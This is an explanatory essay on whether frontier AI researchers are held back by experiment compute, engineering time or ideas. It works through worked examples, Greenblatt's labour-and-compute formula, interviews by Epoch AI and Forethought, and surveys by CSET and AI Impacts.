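# What frontier AI researchers say limits their pace: compute, engineering time or ideas

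## What it means to be limited by compute, by engineering time or by ideas

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their models improve partly because the labs use more computing power to train each generation, and partly because their researchers find better algorithms and training methods, which get more out of the same chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes roughly one third of progress to bigger training runs and the rest to better methods in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the organisation's essay about one of Anthropic's models.

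Better methods come from experiments. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to the training process will help, so someone has to write the code, run it on chips and look at the results. Researchers can run short of experiment compute, meaning chip time for testing research ideas, as distinct from training a final model or serving customers. They can also run short of time to write and debug code, or of ideas worth testing.

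How fast AI will improve depends partly on whether compute, engineering time or ideas are scarcest, because AI systems now do most of the coding. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Research should now move much faster if slow coding was holding researchers back, but only modestly faster if they were mostly waiting for chips. Outsiders know what researchers think about this largely from self-reports, which are people's own statements about their work rather than measurements of it, and different researchers can mean quite different things by the same words.

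### One turn of the research cycle

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A researcher's week includes a few more steps. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics from fewer examples if it trained on the easy ones first. Coming up with that idea and deciding to test it before a dozen others takes the researcher's time but almost no compute.

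Next, the researcher changes the training program, prepares the data in the new order and sets up a second run without the change for comparison. People used to do this by hand, but coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, now do much of it. Because the agents run on chips, some of the cost moves from salaries to compute. The researcher then tries the experiment with a small model on a handful of chips to catch crashes and implausible numbers. This test needs little compute, but debugging can take days.

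Once researchers have written an experiment, it joins the experiment queue, where it waits for chips. How long it waits depends on the team's compute allocation, which means both the share of the lab's chips that the team may use and the process that sets that share. Waiting takes calendar time but uses no labour or chips. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said researchers usually deal with this by keeping several lines of work going at once, because feedback on any one of them may come too slowly.

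Once a run starts, the chips take hours or weeks to finish it, but people still have some work to do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, and its "Run" category includes monitoring runs, fixing failing ones and maintaining large clusters of chips. Afterwards the researcher reads the results and works out whether the improvement is real or was caused by chance or a bug. Then somebody decides whether to drop the idea, change it and try again, or test it at a larger scale, where it will need many more chips and face more competition for them.

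Before coding agents worked well, Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, singled out coding and debugging as the steps that AI could speed up most. That has largely happened. Anthropic now says that writing the code and running the experiment take almost no human time, though they still use compute, and expects that deciding which experiments are worth running will become the harder problem.

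### Four things "compute-bound" can mean

"The queue is always full" describes how busy a cluster is. Any well-run lab would want a full queue, since idle chips waste money, and Epoch AI lists keeping clusters well used as a job in its own right. Researchers can also fill a queue with weak experiments, so a team with too few chips and a team with plenty of chips but few good ideas may both have full queues.

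A researcher who says "my project is waiting on a run" is describing a delay in their own work. The project may be queued behind other people's experiments, in which case a bigger allocation would help. Or the run may take four days, and extra chips would shorten it only if the work divides neatly among them. The researcher may also be making progress on other work in the meantime, if Douglas's account of parallel projects is typical.

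A researcher who would take more chips over another colleague comes closest to describing a compute limit in the strict sense. A team is compute-bound if it would gain more from extra chips than from extra working hours. By the same test, it is engineering-bound if it would gain more from faster coding and debugging than from extra chips, and idea-bound if it has enough chips and staff but too few ideas worth testing. Greenblatt thinks making every employee work faster is worth much more than increasing the number of employees by the same multiple. New colleagues need briefing, and they add their own experiments to the queue. A researcher who would rather have chips than a colleague might therefore still be very glad to write code twice as fast.

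Finally, "the company cannot buy enough chips" is a claim about the company's total supply, and it usually makes sense only from a senior position. A lab divides its chips among customers, large training runs and research. A research team can therefore be short of chips in a company that has plenty, if most of them go to customers, or have all it needs while the company as a whole is short.

### A full queue and a gain from faster coding

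If ten researchers each need two working days to write and debug an experiment, together they have 25 ready to run in a five-day week. Each run uses 64 chips for 24 hours, or 1,536 chip-hours. The team's allocation covers 20 runs a week, equal to about 183 chips running nonstop. The queue therefore grows by five experiments a week, and everyone can truthfully say that the team is short of chips.

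Suppose an AI tool then doubles the team's coding speed. The researchers write 50 experiments instead of 25 but still run only 20, so the queue grows by 30 instead of 5. The team does benefit, though, because it can pick the best 20 from a larger set.

The value of that choice depends on research taste, the skill of judging in advance which experiments are worth running. Researchers with no taste choose at random, so faster coding adds nothing. If they can instead rank their experiments perfectly, and an experiment's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best 20 of 25 average about 60 and the best 20 of 50 about 79, a gain of one third from the same chips. The gain is larger if only one experiment in ten is worth anything. Then 25 experiments include 2.5 good ones on average and 50 include five, and the team can run all the good ones in either case, so its useful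 output doubles.

If the team's chips are doubled, its allocation covers 40 runs a week, but it writes only 25 experiments, so 15 slots a week go empty once the backlog is cleared. Going from 20 runs to 25 raises output by a quarter if the team has no taste in choosing experiments. If it has perfect taste and the experiments' values are evenly spread, output rises by about 5%, because the five extra experiments are the worst ones. The same team with the same full queue would therefore do better to ask for chips if its judgement is poor and for faster coding if its judgement is good.

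Real teams rank ideas before they write any code, and a team that could identify the best 20 on paper would code only those. Faster coding lets a team test 50 candidates at small scale instead of 25, which gives it more evidence for choosing among them. For this to help, the second 25 ideas have to be about as good as the first. If the researchers run out of good ideas by Wednesday, the team is limited by ideas, even though its queue looks the same.

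The team can also spend its spare hours making each run use fewer chips. If the researchers rework an experiment to need 32 chips instead of 64, the same allocation covers 40 runs. Anthropic tests its models on a small version of this task. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach fourfold. A lab's main training code probably has much less room for improvement than a test exercise, because experts have already tuned it for years, but any remaining improvement lets engineering substitute for more chips.

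### Complements, substitutes and a simple formula

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one helps little without more of the other, and substitutes if one can largely replace the other. In a note on Anthropic's coding output, Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR gives left and right shoes as an example of complements, and butter and margarine as an example of substitutes (Kwa, 2026). Research labour and experiment compute are at least partly complements, because researchers need chips to find out whether an idea works and the chips are of no use without researchers. Tadepalli (2026) starts from this point in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Yet labour can also replace some compute, through better choices and more efficient code.

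How far faster research labour can speed up a lab with a fixed supply of chips depends on how easily labour can replace compute. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research. The two inputs are complements when this elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) converts elasticities into speed limits, giving the two inputs equal weight. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra research labour could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast as they do today. At about 0.83 the limit is about 32 times today's pace, and at exactly one there is no limit. Forethought considers the top of this range the most likely for AI research, and statistical estimates from other industries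 a poor guide.

Forethought's most interesting reason is that researchers need experiments, and need chips only to run them. Once algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the biggest training runs, and that these still need as much compute as before. Forethought replies that the biggest runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips for ten years, so the number of near-full-size experiments anyone could run has been falling, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. That is decent evidence against the strong form of the sceptic's claim, though researchers might still have moved faster with more large experiments.

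Greenblatt uses the in-between case, with an elasticity of one, for rough calculations:

progress in algorithms ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress goes up by a factor of about 1.46, and ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress. Doubling only the compute gives about 1.37. The weights are Greenblatt's own assumption, with no statistical fit behind them, and he also finds weights of 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, somewhat plausible. The choice matters a good deal:

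| Change | Labour 0.55, compute 0.45 | Labour 0.7, compute 0.3 | Labour 0.3, compute 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.23 |
| Ten times the labour | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Twice the compute | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.62 |

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. In the formula, labour means how fast the existing staff do everything, from meetings to thinking. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, gives the two inputs equal weight in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She points out that a lab with the same chips must therefore make its researchers about four times as fast to double its pace of algorithmic progress.

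The formula also shows why much more code need not mean much faster progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. Kwa assumes that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 times the output per researcher, a factor that economists and forecasters call uplift. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes algorithms improve about 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that a third of all progress comes from bigger training runs, so the models themselves would improve only about 1.5 times as fast. Each step is shaky. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusions. The estimate could also be too low, because AI surely helps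 with more than code and labs buy more research chips as their staff speed up. Those extra chips are one reason why METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Tadepalli differ on how much of Anthropic's recent speed-up is due to AI.

The formula has no separate term for ideas. It counts both an hour of typing and an hour of hard thought as labour, so it cannot distinguish a team limited by engineering time from one limited by ideas. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, separates the two. In it, coding ability determines how quickly a lab implements its experiments, while research taste determines how well it chooses them and how much it learns from each. As the simulated lab automates more of its coding, each further improvement in coding matters less because the lab runs short of compute for experiments.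 Better taste continues to help because it raises the value of every experiment the chips can run, and it accounts for most of the speedup in the fastest scenarios.

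## Two sets of anonymous interviews with AI researchers, 2024

Greenblatt chose the weights in the labour-and-compute formula by judgement. One way to check such a guess is to ask AI researchers, and two groups of interviewers did roughly this in 2024. For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how they spent their days and which parts of their work AI could take over. They talked mostly about code. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers to imagine a lab with almost unlimited labour, and most of them expected compute to limit its progress.

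The interviews record what all thirteen researchers thought limited them before AI agents wrote most of the labs' code. In October 2024 Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and Forethought quoted this to show how far AI assistance had come. Two years later, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), staff at leading AI companies hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some hand over all their coding.

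### What filled a researcher's day

Owen interviewed eight people for an hour each, all of whom had published at leading machine-learning conferences or had similar experience. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial labs, two came from open-source projects, two were graduate students and one had joined a start-up. Only four had helped to develop large language models, and one of those four tested finished models rather than training them. The interviews are therefore a better guide to AI research in general than to frontier labs.

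Each participant described a typical day, and together they outlined the four-part research cycle that Chan and colleagues later roughly followed. Six of the eight stressed the importance of early planning. One said that a dull or unimportant topic makes the whole project dull or unimportant. But they said planning took little time compared with carrying out the plan, and all eight found engineering and debugging time-consuming. One had spent at least a month writing and testing variants of a single model component. Another expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method, and estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time if it includes everything after the code first fails.

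Nobody timed the researchers' work. Owen could not estimate how much time they spent planning, because planning overlaps with reading other people's work and designing experiments, and suggested that later studies record researchers' screens.

Owen gives two slightly different accounts of how engineering work changes with seniority. In a short summary for Epoch AI's website, Owen wrote that engineering was a core part of everyone's work, even as they became more senior. Owen wrote more cautiously in the full report that engineering was core in most cases, and that senior participants spent less time on it as they moved into managing others. Only two of the eight participants described their jobs as mainly management, so either account is based on very few people. One participant thought that anyone in AI who doesn't do engineering is almost always managing people who do.

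Owen then showed the participants two tasks that other researchers were preparing as tests for AI agents. In one, the agent has to change a trained language model so that it compares fewer pairs of words in a text and needs less compute, then train the altered model a little further and measure how well it works. In the other, the agent has to fix a program in which simultaneous operations on an Nvidia chip interfere with each other.

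Six of the eight thought that an agent able to do at least one of these kinds of work would make a big difference, such as by automating half or more of their working hours. One said that the first task alone would cover 60% of their time, while three others thought automating it would save little. One of those three put the saving at hours or days in a project of several months. This sceptic also said that the worst bugs produce no error message, because the program runs but gives wrong numbers, and doubted that handing over the coding was wise. Writing new code yourself, in this person's view, teaches you which decisions went into it, and you need to know them when a result looks odd.

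That 2024 worry about silent bugs still applies. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*.

Participants in these interviews discussed compute mainly as something needed to run AI agents. Three thought that labs might rather use spare chips for experiments and bigger models than for running agents. At least one lab has since shifted compute toward agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, though it may have started from almost nothing.

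Whether automating half of a researcher's hours would double their progress depends on compute and on whether more of the same work keeps producing gains. Owen did not claim that it would.

### A lab with 900 times the labour

The Forethought interviews took place in March 2024, a year before publication, with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to suppose that compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, but that 30 AI copies of each employee now do the company's work. Each copy has the skills of the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the lab has 30 × 30 = 900 times as much labour. The lab also gets enough extra chips to run the copies, so they don't reduce the compute available for research. Real labs don't get these extra chips, as the OpenAI figure shows.

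Each researcher first chose a past project that had lasted at least a month, estimated how long it would take in this imagined lab, and said what would stop it from going even faster. Next they estimated how quickly the lab would make progress that would normally take three, ten or thirty years. If a researcher named compute as an obstacle, the interviewer went through a list of possible ways around it, such as experiments without bugs or experiments on smaller models.

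Most interviewees said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said extra labour would not speed things up enormously because there was already a backlog of runs. Another listed many places where cheap labour could find improvements, from the model's architecture to the choice of training data, but said the lab would still need compute to test them.

The interviewees' choice of compute is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenario assumes no shortage of labour, which leaves little besides compute, data and the passage of time. Runtime is also not quite the same as a shortage of chips, since some runs would take days on any number of them. At least one interviewee was also glad to learn that most of the others had named compute, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying", meaning AI that rapidly improves itself without needing more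 chips.

The speed estimates are more useful because they show how tight each researcher thought the limit was. The table gives them as multiples of the normal pace, so three years' progress in two years is 1.5 times and 60 years' progress in three years is 20 times. The last three columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | One past project | Overall pace of AI progress | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
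|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 (3 years in 2); 2–2.5 (10 years in 4–5); 3 (30 years in 10) | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 (5 years in 1.5) | 1.5–2 | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly much more | 20 (60 years in 3) | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 (3 years in 0.3); 2.5–3.3 (10 years in 3–4) | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 (3 years in 1); 5–10 (10 years in 1–2) | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 |

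Forethought summarises these estimates as a pace 2 to 20 times faster, although Researcher 1's lowest figure is 1.5. Even the highest figure is far below 900. The researchers stressed how unsure they were, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. Researcher 5's three gains multiply to less than 1.5, yet the same person expected the lab to move at least three times as fast, so most of the speedup would have to come from something other than better-run experiments. Researcher 3 thought that allocating chips and people better could by itself make a whole project 10 to 100 times faster, and the top of that range is five times the speedup they expected for the field. These figures are impressions and shouldn't be combined in one calculation.

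Much of the disagreement is about how well labs already choose their experiments. One researcher said that many people are already good at this and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than all the rest, so a lab that found more of those would gain a great deal. In the earlier worked example, faster coding was also worth more when good experiments were rare. Views also differed on how well labs allocate resources. One view was that labs already use their chips very efficiently, especially for big runs. A researcher who saw more room for improvement said that parts of a company may work on things of doubtful value and that executives can only take in so much information.

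Forethought found the five interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. It also lists several ways the scenario is unrealistic. AI workers would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A lab with so much labour would use some of it to get more chips, by earning money or improving chip design, which would make progress faster than the estimates suggest. Building data centres and meeting business partners might not be automated at the same time as research, which would slow progress down.

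### Small experiments wait for code, large ones for chips

The most useful distinction the interviewees made was between small and large experiments. Labs already test most changes on small models, where the main constraint is the time it takes to write the experiment and any new features it needs. If coding became much faster, a lab could test many more ideas with little extra compute, because each run uses so little.

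Faster debugging saves little on large experiments, because researchers have usually tried them at a small scale first and removed most of the bugs, and the lab still has to pay for the chips. One of Owen's participants said that when a large job fails, they may first check whether the model trains on a single machine, then slowly scale up, adding one complication at a time.

Owen's other interviews show the same split. Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, but for two others it was a substantial part of the job. One of them kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run, and had to consult the scheduling software's documentation to submit them. So on a big cluster, a limited supply of chips also takes up people's working time, and researchers describing their day may count that time as engineering.

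Some methods only work at scale, which limits how far a lab with plenty of labour can get around a compute shortage by replacing large experiments with small ones. One Forethought interviewee gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. One of Owen's participants likewise described new training methods that had never worked on small models. A lab can reduce the problem by picking the smallest scale that still gives a trustworthy answer. Another of Owen's participants proposed testing AI on a version of this skill, predicting from small runs how a method will behave at a large scale.

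This may be the main reason the speed estimates are so far apart. Researcher 3, who expected the fastest progress, thought smaller experiments would make experimental work ten times as fast. Researcher 1, who expected the slowest, put the gain at 5%. With five people this is only suggestive, but economists using company data have run into the same problem. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, labour and compute look like substitutes if compute means all of a lab's research chips, but like complements if it means the number of experiments close in size to the biggest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive and note that nobody knows whether labs need more experiment compute as their biggest training runs grow.

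Some work needs few chips at any scale. One Forethought interviewee said that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular use, depends more on talent than on compute. The same researcher thought that cheap labour could find efficient prompts and supporting software for existing models. In its separate essay on compute bottlenecks, Forethought argues that a lab needs only one such route to work, and would move its labour to whichever route is least limited by chips. That is plausible for a while, but the interviews don't show how far prompts and fine-tuning could go before the lab needed a better underlying model. Outside pure software, data can also be the limit. One researcher pointed out that robotics is short of data from the physical world, which would arrive very slowly compared with the work of 900 times as many researchers.

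### Turning the estimates into an exponent

The Forethought estimates can help to test the labour weight in Greenblatt's formula. If compute stays the same and progress is proportional to labour raised to some exponent *a*, then 900 times the labour makes progress 900^*a* times as fast. Solving for the exponent gives:

*a* = ln(speedup) ÷ ln(900)

The natural logarithm of 900 is about 6.80, so a twofold speedup gives an exponent of 0.69 ÷ 6.80, or about 0.10, and a twentyfold speedup gives 3.00 ÷ 6.80, or about 0.44. Researcher 1's lowest estimate, 1.5 times, gives 0.06. Doubling a lab's labour would speed up progress by about 7% with an exponent of 0.10, by about 36% with 0.44, and by 46% with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55. With 900 times the labour, Greenblatt's weight would make progress about 42 times as fast, twice the most optimistic of the five estimates, but that increase is far outside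 the range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula.

The exponent can also be estimated from labs' spending, without asking anyone to imagine a hypothetical. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab which gets more from its last dollar of chips than from its last dollar of salaries should move money from salaries to chips. If a lab has already divided its spending as well as it can, and if doubling every input doubles research effort, then each input's exponent equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third, 900 times the labour would give roughly a tenfold speedup, well inside the interviewees' range. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the one-third figure covers the whole cost of a model and labs may not divide their spending that well.

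The exponents are still rough. A constant exponent implies the same speedup over three years as over thirty, but the researchers who gave estimates for more than one period expected the speedup to change. Researcher 4's figure falls from 10 times to about 3 as the period gets longer, while Researcher 1's rises from 1.5 to 3. Interviewees gave reasons that could explain each pattern. One thought the easy improvements would run out unless compute grew too. Another expected a new kind of AI model within three to ten years, as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and thought plentiful labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

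The exponent may also shrink as labour grows. Cunningham and colleagues note that in a formula like Greenblatt's, the elasticity (the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%) is constant. In a real lab it could fall as chips become the bottleneck. If the two inputs have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, the lower end of the range that Forethought considers most likely, then 900 times the labour makes progress about 10 times as fast. That implies an average exponent of 0.34, but the exponent falls from 0.50 to about 0.20 as labour increases. The first doubling of labour raises the pace by 40%, whereas applying the average exponent would give only 27%. The interviews may therefore understate the value of a modest increase in labour, such as the one AI tools gave researchers in 2025.

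Two further adjustments raise the exponent. The researchers estimated the pace of all AI progress, but Greenblatt attributes a third of that to bigger training runs, which the extra labour in the scenario would not speed up. Removing that third raises the range from 0.10–0.44 to about 0.13–0.50. The figure of 900 also assumes that 30 copies of a researcher get as much done as one researcher working 30 times as fast. One interviewee doubted this because people on large teams create work for each other, such as code reviews. If the extra copies added nothing, the original range would double to 0.20–0.88.

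### Why both answers can be true of the same project

Owen's eight participants spent their days coding, while most of Forethought's five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. The questions differ much more than the samples do, though all five of Forethought's participants had worked at leading AI companies and at most three of Owen's had worked at large labs.

Suppose a project lasts ten weeks, with one week of planning, six of coding and debugging, and three of waiting for runs. For simplicity, assume the researcher does nothing else during the runs. If asked what takes up their time, the researcher would say coding. With 900 times the labour, the seven weeks of planning and coding would shrink to less than 20 minutes, and the project would take three weeks, almost all of it spent waiting. The project would be about 3.3 times as fast, and the researcher would now say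 that runtime is the limit.

Before the change, this project was limited mainly by engineering time. Doubling the speed of coding would have saved three weeks, while halving the length of the runs would have saved only a week and a half. Afterwards, only shorter or fewer runs save time. To finish the project 20 times as fast as before, the researcher would have to cut the waiting from three weeks to half a week. This is why the highest estimates depend heavily on smaller and better-chosen experiments.

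Neither set of interviews covered the intermediate case, where labour doubles or triples and chips stay the same, which is the most relevant one to a lab whose staff have just got good coding tools. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Managers would still be guessing, but about a change close to ones they have experienced.

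The coding part of the ten-week project has since shrunk in practice. Two of Owen's participants predicted in 2024 that within five years AI agents would write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, and it took about two years. The more pessimistic participants' predictions were poor. One considered a productivity gain of 20–50% from AI assistance extremely optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite later self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about four times in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, though they find the exact sizes hard to interpret. All eight participants correctly expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it took over forming hypotheses and analysing results.

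A later round of interviews gives some idea of how views changed once coding agents had begun to spread. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated AI research in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen participants separated having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Some of them thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. One frontier-lab researcher called human time "a very key constraint on progress" and expected it to stop being one once models could judge their own answers reliably. Field and colleagues, like Forethought, asked what might limit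 automated research in the future, so the 11 mentions of compute are weak evidence of how many of the 25 were short of chips that summer.

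## Surveys that asked researchers about compute and talent

A few dozen interviews can show why some researchers feel short of chips, but not how common that feeling is. Surveys reach far more people, though seldom many at frontier labs. The larger surveys went mostly to people who had published papers, wherever they worked. Anthropic surveyed its own staff in 2025, but the survey was about how they use Claude.

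### Georgetown's survey of researchers in the United States

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that most researchers surveyed in 2022 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University worried more about talent and data than about compute. The survey asked whether compute limited their own work. Proposals for a National AI Research Resource in the United States would spend $2.25 billion on the assumption that progress in AI depends on access to compute.

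CSET collected the addresses of 27,172 researchers at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences. Most were academics, so it added 3,894 people from industry, some with AI job titles and others with technical jobs at 46 AI start-ups. In the spring and summer of 2022, 410 people completed the questionnaire and another 123 answered part of it. Of those who completed it, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government. Eighty-four of the industry respondents worked at companies with more than 500 employees, a category that includes Google but also any other large company with AI engineers.

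Respondents first rated how important several factors had been to the success of their most significant project of the past five years. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings are weak evidence about what limits research, because a researcher can consider talent essential and already have plenty of it.

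The budget question is more useful because respondents had to choose. Gelles and colleagues asked what they would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Of the respondents, 52% said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

That is close to a choice between chips and labour, but it measures what extra money would buy, and a small project may gain more from hiring someone than from spending the same amount on chips. Hiring someone is also different from speeding up coding. The paper combines the answers for researchers with those for programmers and engineers, so it doesn't show whether respondents lacked people to think of experiments or people to code them.

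Respondents also reported how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned projects for lack of compute, data or available researchers. They had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, but had revised them about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers. Lack of compute had led 76% of respondents to revise projects at least sometimes, while 43% had never rejected a project for that reason. Lack of compute seems to have changed projects more often than it stopped them.

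Compute ranked above people, reversing the earlier order, when CSET asked which resources from the government would be useful. Respondents could pick several, and 325 picked grants, 268 compute and only 148 technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people like flexible help, and that respondents may have pictured technical staff as unvetted outsiders. Respondents seemed to value labour much more when they could choose whom to hire.

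### Why academics did not ask for more chips

Gelles and colleagues found few differences between academics and people in industry, contrary to the popular view that academics are much shorter of compute. Academics had spent less money on compute for their most compute-intensive project, yet they reported a similar number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). Many academics use machines that their university has already paid for, so their reported spending can be close to zero. They may also use slower chips, in which case the same number of GPU-hours would give them less compute. Academics more often said that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the past two years, but they weren't significantly more worried about the next decade.

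In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita attribute this to the projects academics choose. They say academics with little compute have learned to work without it and have settled in subfields that need little. One survey respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

In a survey about what limits research, someone who gave up on training large models years ago has no rejected project to report, and may honestly rank hiring as the main limit. Their answer describes what limits the work they chose, but shows little about what they would have done with more chips.

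The same sorting probably works in the other direction at frontier labs, with the labs attracting people who want to train very large models. The heavy compute users in CSET's sample fit this pattern. They worried more about future access to compute and more often changed their plans for lack of it. According to CSET's report on the survey, they also more often put compute first in their budgets.

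Even these heavy users used far less compute than a frontier lab. Their bracket began at about 50,000 GPU-hours for the most compute-intensive project of the past five years. The imaginary ten-person team with the full queue described earlier uses about 30,700 chip-hours a week, so it would pass that mark in less than two weeks. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits progress on large general-purpose models, but say this affects only a small minority of AI researchers. Frontier labs employ much of that minority.

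CSET asked nearly the right question, but it did so before coding agents existed, and few of its respondents can have worked at the labs where the answer matters most. Its main findings seem stable for the people it reached. According to the notes to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, adding 47 people recruited through personal networks left the core results unchanged.

### Half the researchers or dearer chips

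AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. Each person answered a random subset of the questions. Some questions asked respondents to imagine that one input to AI research had been scarcer, in most cases over the past decade, and to estimate how much less AI capabilities would have progressed.

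| What respondents imagined | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Cost of computing hardware falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |

Compute seems to matter more than twice as much as researchers partly because the two questions describe changes of different sizes. If hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, the same money buys a quarter as many chips by the end of the period, which amounts to halving the chips twice. If each halving reduces progress by the same proportion, that proportion is about 37%, because two such reductions leave about 40% of the progress (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40). By this estimate, halving compute reduces progress by 37% and halving researcher effort reduces it by 25%, which is a much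 smaller gap. The figure for compute should be somewhat higher than 37%, because the fourfold shortfall would have built up gradually.

The 25% is close to what Greenblatt's formula implies. With a labour weight of 0.55, halving the labour makes algorithms improve 32% more slowly. If a third of progress comes from bigger training runs, and those continue as before, total progress slows by about 21%. This supports the weight only modestly, because the respondents were judging a whole field over ten years and Greenblatt was thinking of one lab.

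The funding answer fits the others poorly. If halving the money halved both the researchers and the chips, the estimates above would imply a loss of about 53%, but the median respondent said 35%. Respondents may have assumed that researchers would have carried on with less money, or these numbers may be too rough to combine.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in October 2023 with a much larger group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from authors at six leading publication venues, a response rate of 15%. Respondents again thought that a slower fall in the cost of compute would have reduced AI progress the most. They thought less researcher effort and less progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least, although in 2022 the median estimated loss had been as large for algorithms as for data.

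Grace and colleagues stress that respondents thought all five inputs mattered substantially, and take this as evidence that cheap computing was not the dominant cause of progress. They also received more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

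Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked experts how unlimited compute would affect the pace of AI research, and 51.2% said it would at least double it. Forethought's interviews covered the opposite case, in which labour was nearly unlimited. The 2019 survey didn't ask the same question about unlimited talent or data, so its results can't be used to rank compute against those inputs.

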